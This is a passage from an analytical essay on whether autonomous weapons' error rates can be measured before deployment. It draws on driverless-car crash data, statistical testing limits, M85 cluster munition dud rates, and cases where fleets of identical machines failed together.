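With b = 0.5, going from 170 to 271 million miles would have cut the rate of injury crashes by about a fifth and raised the reduction from 82% to 86%, but the reduction stayed at 82%. Between 56.7 and 271 million miles, Waymo's reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians rose only from 92% to 93%, and its reduction in injury crashes at intersections stayed at 96%. This looks more like Jones's early drop followed by a plateau than like Duane's continuing improvement.

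Waymo expanded into new cities during this period, so harder driving may have offset improvements in its software and kept the rate level. Other drivers also cause many of the remaining crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and *Rise of the machines*, the full study behind the institute's figures, found that driverless vehicles were seldom the ones that struck. Better software can prevent only some of those collisions. Whatever the reason, if the rate stays level, twice the mileage will lead to about twice as many injury crashes.

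This fleet also had much better conditions for learning than a fleet of weapons would. The cars come back with their recordings, US regulators require crash reports, and nobody is trying to deceive the sensors on a large scale. According to Quartz (2026), the cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Even so, IIHS considers the national reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates. Crash rates per mile also leave out outages in which many driverless cars stop at once.

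### Cummings's warning for weapons

Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, draws a more pessimistic lesson from the driverless car industry. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) sorts California's driverless car crashes in 2023 into four groups.

| Type of crash | Share |
|---|---|
| Possible false detection, where the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there | 50% |
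| Poor response to something unexpected that another person did | 33% |
| Missed detection of a real obstacle | 10% |
| Bad plan despite seeing the scene correctly | 7% |

According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only missed detections and bad plans. The types of failure behind 83% of the crashes emerged only after the cars were on real streets. In one case in San Francisco, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The car hit her, lost track of her once she was underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over.

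Cummings infers false detections from crashes in which another driver hits a driverless car from behind. She is concerned that these make up half of driverless crashes but only about 30% of human ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a larger share of crashes does not mean a higher rate. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 30 of them. *Rise of the machines* found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes overall and was hit from behind 40% less often. Over the same distance, Waymo would have 32 crashes and be hit from behind in 18 of them, or 56%. The high share could mean that the cars are even better at avoiding other kinds of crash.

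The wider warning still holds despite this objection. Braking for a non-existent obstacle is usually harmless, but a weapon that detects a non-existent target may attack whatever is there. Cummings also points out that every driverless car company relies on remote staff to help cars in difficulty, so the crash figures are for software with human help. She thinks weapons move too fast for people to supervise them this way.

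In late 2025 Waymo had to recall the software in all its cars because they kept driving around stopped school buses. The case fits Scharre's worry about identical machines, since every car had the fault, and also the engineers' reply, since the company could correct all of them. No child was hurt, but with weapons such a fault could be discovered through a wrongful attack. Cummings therefore wants governments to build physical test ranges instead of relying on simulation, though she does not favour a ban. Her separate criticism of generative AI in weapons relies heavily on tests of GPT-4 and other models of that period, and is out of date.

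### Are people worse?

Optimists can also argue that autonomous weapons only need to be better than soldiers, not perfect. Arkin, the roboticist whom Kallenborn cites, reasons that a machine need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed the target, and that it has no fear or anger to distort its judgement.

The Vincennes shootdown partly supports this argument. Early investigators blamed "scenario fulfillment", in which people ignore evidence that doesn't fit the attack they expect. Later studies attributed the error more to the confusing displays. Either way, a simple program that compared successive altitudes would have detected that the airliner was climbing. In the Patriot shootdowns, however, the software misclassified the aircraft and the crews trusted it.

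A fair comparison would need the share of attacks that hit the wrong target, for people and machines under similar conditions. The familiar figures on friendly fire instead measure its share of a military's own combat deaths. By the usual count, it caused about a quarter of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, but that share was high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans. The same mistakes would have made up a much smaller share in a bloodier war, and the figure leaves out civilians.

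Even deciding whose error to count can be difficult. Ding attributes three friendly-fire incidents to Patriot in 2003, or 25% of its 12 engagements. But in one of the three, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after its radar had locked on to the aircraft. A strict count would treat that as the pilot's error. Comparing drivers is already hard because, as IIHS notes, people fail to report around half of all crashes. Soldiers have stronger reasons not to report their errors, and some of the witnesses are dead. Arkin may well be right about some kinds of attack, but we cannot tell from these figures.

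A lower average error rate would not necessarily reduce the risk of mass failure. The earlier fleet of 10,000 drones had ten expected errors per operation, nine of them independent, and a 1 in 10,000 risk of total failure from a shared cause. If engineers removed nine tenths of the independent errors, the expected number would fall to about two. If soldiers would have made 20 errors in the same attacks, the drones would now make about a tenth as many on average, but the risk of total failure would still be 1 in 10,000.

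Reliability growth is least effective against a shared cause of this kind. Independent errors give engineers many small warnings, each of which can lead to a repair. A shared cause may disable or misdirect the whole fleet without warning, so engineers would have to find it before the weapons were in use.

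## Can the error rate be measured before deployment?

Every fleet calculation so far has used an assumed error rate, so the results are only as good as that assumption. People who think armies can manage failure rates usually expect testing to measure the real rate before a weapon is deployed. However, Kallenborn expects some countries to skimp on tests, Scharre distrusts estimates for rare accidents, and anyone worried about interactions between weapons will object that trials of a single weapon leave them out. Simple arithmetic also limits what even a well-funded and honest test programme can establish.

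### The rule of three

Suppose a weapon goes through n trials without an unintended engagement. Its error rate p may still be above zero, because a weapon that rarely errs can get through a short test by luck. As with a fleet's uses, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any error rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore the one for which

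(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3/n after n trials without an error. After 3,000 such trials, the bound is about one in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

To justify expecting fewer than one unintended engagement in 100,000 uses, an army needs about 300,000 error-free trials, all representative of real use. That is 30 times as many flights as Ukraine's Hornets made against Russia in about three months. More generally, the army needs three such trials for every use it plans, so the test programme has to grow with the fleet.

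A weapon that only just meets the standard, with a true error rate of one in 100,000, has a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 trials without an error. To have an even chance of passing, it needs an error rate of about one in 433,000.

Testers can allow for a few errors if they run more trials. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study of a cluster munition, gives the figures in the first two rows below. The last row comes from the same formula.

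| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials if none fails | If one fails | If two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 |

An army has to decide before testing how many failures it will allow. King and colleagues suggest that testers who see a failure can carry on until they reach the next column, but this isn't strictly valid. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, point out that extending a failed test gives a bad system extra chances to pass. In the middle row, one such extension raises the chance of passing a weapon that is exactly at the limit from 5% to about 7.6%.

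The table also shows that modest claims are practical to test. An army that buys drones by the ten thousand can surely fly 3,000 of them to check Kallenborn's 0.1%. Testing becomes difficult when the fleet is so large that an error rate of 0.1% is too high.

### How engineers found the limit

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines this problem for flight software that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If the software failed at exactly that rate, testers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

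Repairing faults during testing doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli examined an experimental program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed faults. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed for one exception, which may matter for weapons. Software that makes decisions rarely but runs quickly on a test computer takes far less time to test. A drone's recognition software can work through recorded video, and if each encounter lasts ten seconds, 35 computers could replay 300,000 encounters in a day. The obstacle is that the army would need 300,000 separate recordings that resemble the coming war, and somebody would have to know the right answer for each one.

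Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by asking what a person with no prior opinion should believe after testing. If the software runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, that person should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To give even odds that it will run for a million hours after the same test, a person would need to have been almost that confident before testing began.

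A developer's good record gives only limited support for believing that its next system will be reliable enough. If a company's method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one falls short is still one in 12. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining a good record with a successful test helps, but not dramatically.

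The best-known version of the calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which found that developers of driverless cars would have to drive millions or even billions of miles to demonstrate reliability. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the rule of three, showing that driverless cars are at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that 100 cars driving around the clock would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars had almost covered it by June 2026, but mostly in service, so most of the evidence came after deployment.

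However, Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

### Ways to manage with fewer trials

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving for assisted and automated cars. All ten had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

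One of the more promising methods is to split a rare failure into two more common steps. Suppose a drone attacks a wrong target only if its camera software misreads a vehicle and a separate check then misses the mistake. The error rate is the chance of a misreading multiplied by the chance that the check misses it. To show that the product is below one in 100,000, it is enough to show that each part is below about one in 316. That takes roughly 1,170 trials of each step without a failure, or about 2,300 in total instead of 300,000. (Each step needs slightly more than 95% confidence for the two together to reach it.)

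This greatly reduces the testing needed, but engineers have to test the check on the kinds of misreadings the camera software will make in war. Staging 1,170 easy mistakes will teach them little about how it handles hard ones. If the check uses similar software, it may well miss the same vehicles.

Evidence from earlier use can help too. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) worked out an example in which a driverless car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assumed 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under that assumption, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure provided as much evidence as about 120 failure-free summer scenarios.

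With 200 successful summer scenarios, the winter record raised confidence that the failure rate was below one in 1,000 from 84% to 90%. Most of that confidence came from the example's starting assumption, which was 80% confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000. By the rule of three, 200 successful trials alone can rule out only rates above 1.5%. Prior beliefs this strong need good grounds. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong. An army moving to a new front has less reason than a car company to assume that conditions will be no worse.

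Simulation could provide 300,000 trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a way to make simulation results more trustworthy. Engineers run a few trials both in reality and in simulation, measure the simulator's average error, and use it to correct the results of many more simulations. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same method to robots that handle objects, where real trials alone are too few to give reliable estimates.

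Checking a simulator against paired real trials should work well for a robot that drops one cup in five, but it is much less useful for rare errors. Suppose simulation and reality agree in all of 1,000 paired trials. By the rule of three, the simulator could still miss a kind of error that occurs up to three times in 1,000 uses, and running a billion more simulations wouldn't reveal it. Simulation is a good way to find faults, but an estimated error rate of one in 100,000 that rests on it depends mostly on the simulator being accurate.

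### The M85 in trials and in war

Cluster munitions offer the best historical comparison of failure rates in trials and in war, because armies fired them in huge numbers and the failures stayed on the ground, where people could count them. A cluster shell opens in the air and scatters small bombs called bomblets. A bomblet that doesn't explode is called a dud and can kill someone years later.

The M85, an Israeli bomblet, has a second mechanism meant to destroy it if it fails to explode on landing. Many people considered it the most reliable of its kind. Many countries, including Norway, bought it because its failure rate in tests was near 1%, according to Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears unexploded weapons and opposes cluster munitions.

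King and colleagues, one of whom was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, compared those results with what clearance teams found after Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon.

| | Bomblets | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British planning assumption, Iraq 2003 | – | – | 0.74% |
| Norwegian trial, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.1% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 804 | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
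| Lebanon, site CBU 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The rate in Lebanon was about ten times the rate in the trial. These counts leave out shells that failed to open properly. Including them would raise the rate at the last site to 25%.

The Norwegian trial was large enough to measure the dud rate under test conditions quite precisely. Its 104 duds put that rate between about 0.9% and 1.3%, but the rate in war was different.

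The Lebanese figures are flawed too, because clearance teams reported only places where they found duds, so the researchers couldn't have picked a site where every M85 had exploded. At another site, a clearance group estimated a rate of only 1.5% to 3%, though it expected to find more duds in a fuller search. The average for all M85s in Lebanon may therefore have been below 10%. But biased selection can't explain the whole gap between the trials and Lebanon. If bomblets failed independently at the trial rate, the three shells at CBU 805 would have left 17 or more duds about once in a trillion attempts.

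Nobody outside Israel can calculate the M85's average failure rate, because Israel has not released the number it fired. Estimates based on Israeli media reports put the total for all types of submunition at around four million, most of them older American models without self-destruct mechanisms. Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* reports that clearance experts put the average failure rate for many of the Israeli submunitions at about 25%.

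The better-known British figures show how a wrong error rate distorts the expected number of failures across a fleet. British guns fired 102,802 M85 submunitions in Iraq in 2003. At the planning failure rate of 0.74%, about 760 would have been duds. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there usually found two or three duds per shell and sometimes four, from which King and colleagues estimate a total of between 4,000 and 8,000. Their estimate relies on one person's recollection, but it fits with the later counts in Lebanon.

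### Why the trials were wrong

The Norwegian range was flat and covered with hard gravel, which sets off an impact fuze reliably. The trial therefore tested the self-destruct mechanism, the part that was supposed to make the M85 safe, in only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets. The mechanism failed in nine of those 35.

The dud rate also depended on the propellant charge. A stronger charge spins the shell faster, which can damage bomblets as they leave it. In the trial, the dud rate was 0.92% with the weaker charge and 1.47% with the stronger one. Israel has guns that can fire an even stronger charge. Wartime use also involves rough handling, hurried crews, poor storage, soft ground and trees.

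But most of those wartime problems were absent in Lebanon. King and colleagues describe the conditions as favourable, with hard ground, good weather and professional crews under little stress. They also doubt that the bomblets' age made much difference. Many duds had visible damage from spin or collisions, but the study doesn't show why such damage would have been ten times as common as in Norway. Much of the gap remains unexplained, so it would have been very hard to predict.

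The M85 results can't be used to calculate an autonomous drone's error rate in combat from its error rate in trials. Duds come from faults in fuzes and explosives, whereas an attack on the wrong target can come from faults in recognition software. King and colleagues also think the gap between trials and combat is larger for bomblets than for other ammunition, because bomblets are so light and sensitive to their surroundings. But the M85 does show that a careful trial of thousands of weapons can be wrong by a factor of ten, even when the weapon is simple, the enemy is not interfering with it and the design stays the same. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), published as some European states considered returning to cluster munitions, maintains that no newer model changes the study's main conclusions.

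### Why recognition trials may not carry over

Recognition software learns from examples and may fail on scenes unlike them. In a 2026 policy paper, ARI, an American advocacy group, gives the example of software trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly in Germany or Russia because the landscape looks different. Such software can report high confidence in a wrong answer, so the operator gets no warning.

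Suppose a fraction g of the uses in war take place in conditions that the trials left out. If nobody knows how the weapon behaves in those conditions, its overall error rate could be as high as about 3/n + g after n trials without an error. With g at one in 1,000, even 300,000 error-free trials can't rule out an error rate of one in 1,000. This is the worst case, since software that works in rain and fog will probably cope with drizzle, but that is an engineer's judgement rather than a trial result.

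Conditions also change during a war. New uniforms, for example, could make unchanged software worse at recognising combatants (Colijn and Podar, 2025, *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Arthur Holland Michel, a UN researcher quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, argues that battlefields will always vary more than the data used to build and test a system.

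Random trials also leave out the enemy, who can look for rare errors and make them common. Armies can and should have their own people play the enemy, but this only produces a list of tricks that worked. Turning that list into an error rate requires guessing how often a real enemy will find them.

Strictly, every software update creates a new weapon that has had no trials. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the new version for a long time. An army that updates its drones every month would need 10,000 trials a day to show an error rate of one in 100,000 for each version. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work.

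Replaying old recordings through a new version of the software is a sensible shortcut that will catch many mistakes. It becomes less useful with repetition, because engineers who keep correcting the software until it passes the same recordings are fitting it to those recordings. The frequent updates that should lower the error rate therefore also make it harder to measure.

### What armies have published

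Recent publicly reported trials of autonomous weapons fall far short of these numbers. The Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target by itself provides a single success, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 95% by the exact version of the rule of three. Armies and manufacturers publicise demonstrations, but no army seems to have published how many trials an autonomous weapon went through and how many wrong targets it chose.

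The United States has reduced independent oversight of weapons testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently oversees realistic trials of major weapons, to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size. The armed services still run the trials, so the cut doesn't necessarily mean fewer trials, but it leaves fewer people outside the services to check whether test conditions resemble war. Hegseth has also called for the department to adopt AI at "wartime speed". ARI interprets the department's position as a judgment that moving slowly is worse than fielding systems before resolving questions about their safety and reliability.

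### What would settle the question

It would be most useful for armies to publish the number of trials and errors, the conditions and the software version. ARI wants Congress to require a similar standard document before the Pentagon awards a contract, listing the assessments performed, the training data and the known ways the system fails. If publishing the figures would help an enemy, armies could share them in confidence with allies or inspectors.

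Trial figures alone would not be enough. Critics of the M85 submunition counted duds in Lebanon and showed that it failed more often in combat than trials had suggested. Errors by autonomous weapons are harder to count, because a crater where a bus stood looks much like one where a missile launcher stood. An army could still investigate a random sample of strikes. If it checked 3,000 and found no unintended engagements, it could conclude with about 95% confidence that the error rate in that campaign was below 0.1%, without assuming that a test range resembles a battlefield. The sample would have to be drawn from all strikes, including those far behind enemy lines, which are hard to investigate.

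Comparing error rates in trials and in the field for several weapons would show analysts how far trials can be trusted. If errors were consistently two or three times as common in the field, planners could allow for the difference and still make useful estimates of failures across a fleet. If the ratio ranged from one to a hundred with no clear pattern, an army could learn little about the error rate to expect in its next war, even from 300,000 error-free trials.

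## How often do identical machines fail at the same time?

Trials of one weapon at a time don't show how often a whole fleet will fail at once. The best evidence comes from real cases in which many identical machines failed together, though most of the machines were not weapons. In each case, the trigger was something the machines shared: their code, an update, an outside service or their surroundings.

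### Shared code

The timing error behind the 1991 deaths at Dhahran could affect every Patriot battery that ran the same software. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains the error. When the radar detected a Scud, the software predicted where the missile would appear next and ignored everything outside that area. The prediction depended on the system's clock, which counted tenths of a second from when the computer started. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so converting the count into a form the software could use lost a little precision.

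After eight hours the clock was wrong by less than three hundredths of a second, but a Scud moves so fast that the predicted area was already 55 metres off. After about 20 hours it was 137 metres off, and the system could no longer track a Scud. On 25 February, Alpha Battery, which defended the air base, had been running for over 100 hours. Its predicted area was 687 metres off, and it never fired.

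Six batteries defended Dhahran's airfields and ports. GAO doesn't say how long the other five had been running, so anywhere from one to six batteries may have been unable to track a Scud, and the problem could have gone unnoticed until a missile arrived.

On 11 February, 14 days before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the predicted area shifted by 20% in eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50%, the point at which tracking fails, after 20 hours. Army officials didn't expect such long runs and didn't do this calculation. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, crews could have removed the error by restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

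American F-22 fighters also had a hidden software fault. On 10 February 2007, during their first overseas deployment, their navigation failed on the way from Hawaii to Japan. In the most convincing account, Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch*, which quotes an Air Force spokesman, six of the 12 aircraft malfunctioned and all 12 turned back. FlightGlobal also reported that 12 turned back, and the Air Force's first statement, reported by Cole (2007) in *Software issues force Raptors to turn back*, gave the same total. A CNN broadcast quoted in *That Deaf Dumb and Blind Jet* (2007) instead referred to eight aircraft, six of them affected.

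None of these accounts explains why six aircraft were unaffected. The fault appeared as the jets crossed the International Date Line, according to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007). If those six had not yet reached the line, the fault disabled every aircraft that crossed it.

Accounts also differ on how severe the F-22 failure was. An Air Force general called it "a minor issue", but Don Shepperd, a retired general, told CNN that the jets had lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications (Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*). The claim about the fuel systems comes only from Shepperd. The Air Force later said that the fault had crippled navigation and hindered communications, and that restarting the systems didn't help. At least one jet could still communicate, because its pilot contacted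 the manufacturer in flight. The failure was serious, and the jets returned safely partly because the weather was good and tanker aircraft could lead them home.

Engineers found the fault within hours and fixed it within days, and the Air Force then corrected all of its roughly 87 F-22s. Thomas Christie, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told *Government Executive* ("Raptor's Roost," 2007) that it is "almost impossible to thoroughly test everything" in such complex software. His office had tested the F-22 extensively at bases in California and Nevada, thousands of miles from the date line.

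### A shared update

An update can trigger a fault that has been in the software for months. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, makes Falcon, a program that protects Windows computers. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a file of new detection rules with 21 input fields, but Falcon could handle only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), Falcon tried to read memory it should not have accessed, and the computers crashed.

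In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update made more than eight million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reported. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems they relied on. Earlier updates for the same feature, which CrowdStrike had introduced that February, had caused no trouble. The faulty update checked a 21st input field, but the software supplied only 20. SC Magazine UK reports that CrowdStrike had no test for rules that looked for a specific value in the 21st field, so the mismatch went unnoticed.

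CrowdStrike replaced the file in about 80 minutes, but computers that could not start were unable to download the replacement, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. About 99% of the usual number of computers were back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to a random 1% of its customers' computers and waited an hour, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. An army that updates all its drones on the same night takes a similar risk.

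### A shared service

Machines with no faults can still fail together if they all need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests created a backlog, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

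In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Requests for help rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., five hours after the first signals failed, and the company suspended the service 55 minutes later. Service resumed in most areas the next day.

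The number of cars that failed is less certain. SFCTA, the county transport authority, says over 1,500 taxis stalled, but that is almost twice the number of taxis in the area. It probably counted stops rather than individual taxis, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes the figure that way. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

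The taxis caused harm even by stopping. SFCTA reports that stalled taxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Taxis also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that these jams are hard to clear if remote staff treat each car as independent, because one car may have to move before another can.

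Such a failure depends on fleet size. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the fleet normally sends ten. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. A fleet half as large would send 15 requests a minute in the same power cut, so almost no car would wait for long. Waymo had introduced its confirmation checks when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

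In August 2025, a worldwide outage of the Starlink satellite network disconnected about two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats during a test off California, and they drifted for almost an hour. Reuters reported this from internal Navy documents (Marine Link, *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX*, 2026). The boats had no backup link. Four months earlier, the Navy had found that Starlink had trouble carrying enough data to control several vehicles at once.

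A drifting boat can be dangerous too. In another Navy test, a software fault stalled a drone boat, and a second boat hit it and vaulted over its deck, Jeans reported for Reuters.

### Shared surroundings

Light shows with hundreds of identical drones are the closest civilian equivalent to a swarm. In Melbourne on 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 of them in wind above the manufacturer's limit of 15.6 knots, and 427 ended up in the harbour. The timeline comes from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025).

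Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, 45 were reporting errors, mostly because the wind had pushed them out of position. Half a minute later, 123 were reporting errors. The swarm moved into its display area, where the wind was more than twice the limit, and within another 30 seconds more than half the drones had errors. The pilot ordered them to hold position, but they were already colliding. They had no sensors for avoiding each other and relied on every drone being in the right place at the right time. About two minutes after take-off, the control computer lost contact with almost 400 drones in 20 seconds.

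The wind started the failure, but the drones' safety features made it worse. Many switched to an emergency mode, descended and landed in the water, though descending might have been sensible over a field.

A similar display failed at the Vivid Sydney festival on 25 May 2026. Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) reports that 89 of about 1,000 drones came down, 83 in the water and six on a boardwalk. Nobody was hurt. The operator, Skymagic, said radio conditions changed unexpectedly after take-off, which made some drones' positions inaccurate. *Earth-Bound* (Nelson, 2026) describes a technical fault that led to a cascading failure. The organisers replaced the remaining drone shows with fireworks. Skymagic's explanation is provisional, because ATSB (2026) opened an investigation that it expected to finish in the last quarter of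 the year.

In war, an enemy can create bad surroundings deliberately. The microwave weapon that brought down 49 drones at once in Indiana did exactly that.

### Could anyone have foreseen them?

An army can look for shared causes of failure before deploying a fleet by listing what the weapons have in common and asking what would happen if each item went wrong.

| What the machines share | Question to ask beforehand | Case it might have prevented |
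|---|---|---|
| Code | Is there a date, place or running time that all of them will reach? | Patriot, F-22 |
| Update | How many will receive it before anyone knows that it works? | CrowdStrike |
| Service | Can it help all of them at once, and what do they do without it? | Waymo, Navy boats |
| Surroundings | Which conditions would put all of them outside their limits? | Melbourne, perhaps Sydney |

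The Melbourne failure was the easiest to foresee. The evening before, the pilot had cut short a test with ten drones because the wind was well above the limit. On the night of the show, the control screen displayed the wind speed affecting the drones, but the pilot didn't know about that display and the software gave no warning. The operator now sends up single drones to measure the wind before a show. The Army also had the figures it needed to foresee the Patriot failure. A list of the equipment the Navy boats shared would have had Starlink near the top.

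The taxi failure was harder to foresee. Darkened traffic lights are an obvious risk in an earthquake-prone city, but Waymo's system had handled them before, and only a calculation or a large rehearsal would have shown that the remote staff could not keep up. The questions in the table would have helped a reviewer look in the right place for the F-22 and CrowdStrike faults, but would not have identified the mistakes in the code.

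Shared causes of failure are easier to identify in hindsight, because a modern drone probably has thousands of features in common with the rest of its fleet, and most will never cause trouble. A list of these features can help engineers decide what to test and where to add a backup, but it doesn't show how likely any of them is to fail.

### The size of the failures

| Case | Machines exposed | Machines that failed | Time to stop or repair | Result |
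|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | 6 batteries at Dhahran | at least 1 | 15 days from first data to repair | did not fire; 28 deaths |
| F-22, 2007 | 12 | 6 | days | returned safely |
| Melbourne, 2023 | 500 | 427 | most lost within about 2½ minutes | fell into harbour |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | unknown | over 8 million | 10 days to restore about 99% | stopped working |
| Navy boats, 2025 | unknown | about 24 | almost an hour | drifted |
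| Waymo, 2025 | 829 | unknown (1,593 stops) | 55 minutes to suspend service | blocked traffic and emergency crews |
| Sydney, 2026 | about 1,000 | 89 | cause under investigation | fell into harbour and onto boardwalk |

These cases show that identical machines can fail together. Even if each drone in the Melbourne show had a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, 427 or more would fail in fewer than one show in 10^60.

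The cases also support the partial-shock models over the beta-factor model, in which a shared cause disables every unit. The two drone displays lost 85% and 9% of their machines, so similar triggers can disable very different shares of similar fleets.

But the table is a poor guide to how large such failures usually are, because people noticed these cases for their size. Suppose that out of 1,000 shared faults, 900 disable 0.5% of a fleet, 90 disable 10% and 10 disable 85%. The average loss is 2.2%. If the press reports only the 100 larger failures, the average reported loss is 17.5%, about eight times the true average.

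The table also understates how often machines fail together, because small failures go unreported and organisations may keep large ones private. The Navy's lost connections became public only because Reuters saw internal documents. Waymo initially claimed its figures on stalled robotaxis were confidential, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported its reluctance to share them.

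### Why there is still no failure correlation for weapons

Calculating a failure correlation requires data on ordinary days as well as disasters. At the Melbourne drone show, the chance that two randomly chosen drones were both lost was about 73%. Suppose that in every other show each drone has an independent 0.2% chance of failing, which on average means one loss per show in a fleet of 500. The correlation then depends on how often shows like Melbourne's happen.

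| Frequency of a show like Melbourne's | Failure correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 |

The accident is therefore consistent with any correlation from near zero to very high. The other cases have the same problem, and several also lack a count of the machines exposed.

Even a good figure for light shows or taxis could not simply be applied to weapons. No machine attacked the wrong target in any of the seven cases. Most stopped, drifted or fell, and the Patriot battery did harm by failing to fire. In *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), about the Sydney failure, Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue that safety depends on how aircraft respond to faults as well as on preventing them. A fleet of weapons that stops attacking when something goes wrong would mostly fail as the taxis did. That could still be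 disastrous for troops relying on it, but it would not produce thousands of wrongful attacks.

A drone that can choose targets without a radio link is less exposed to a lost satellite network or an overloaded control room than Waymo's taxis or the Navy's boats are. But if its code or map is wrong, it may keep attacking, and without a link nobody can tell it to stop. Autonomy may therefore reduce harmless mass failures but not the most dangerous ones.

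### What records would help

To estimate the correlation, an army would need a record of every operation, including those in which nothing went wrong. For each one, it would need to record how many weapons took part, which software, maps and outside services they used, where and when they flew, how many failed, and when and why each failure happened. It would also need to separate wrongful attacks from crashes and safe stops.

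California's rules for driverless taxis show how a regulator can start tracking failures. They define a reportable stop as one of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, so in principle analysts can compare companies. But Waymo's filing shows that a count of stops without their causes combines stops due to ordinary traffic with real failures.

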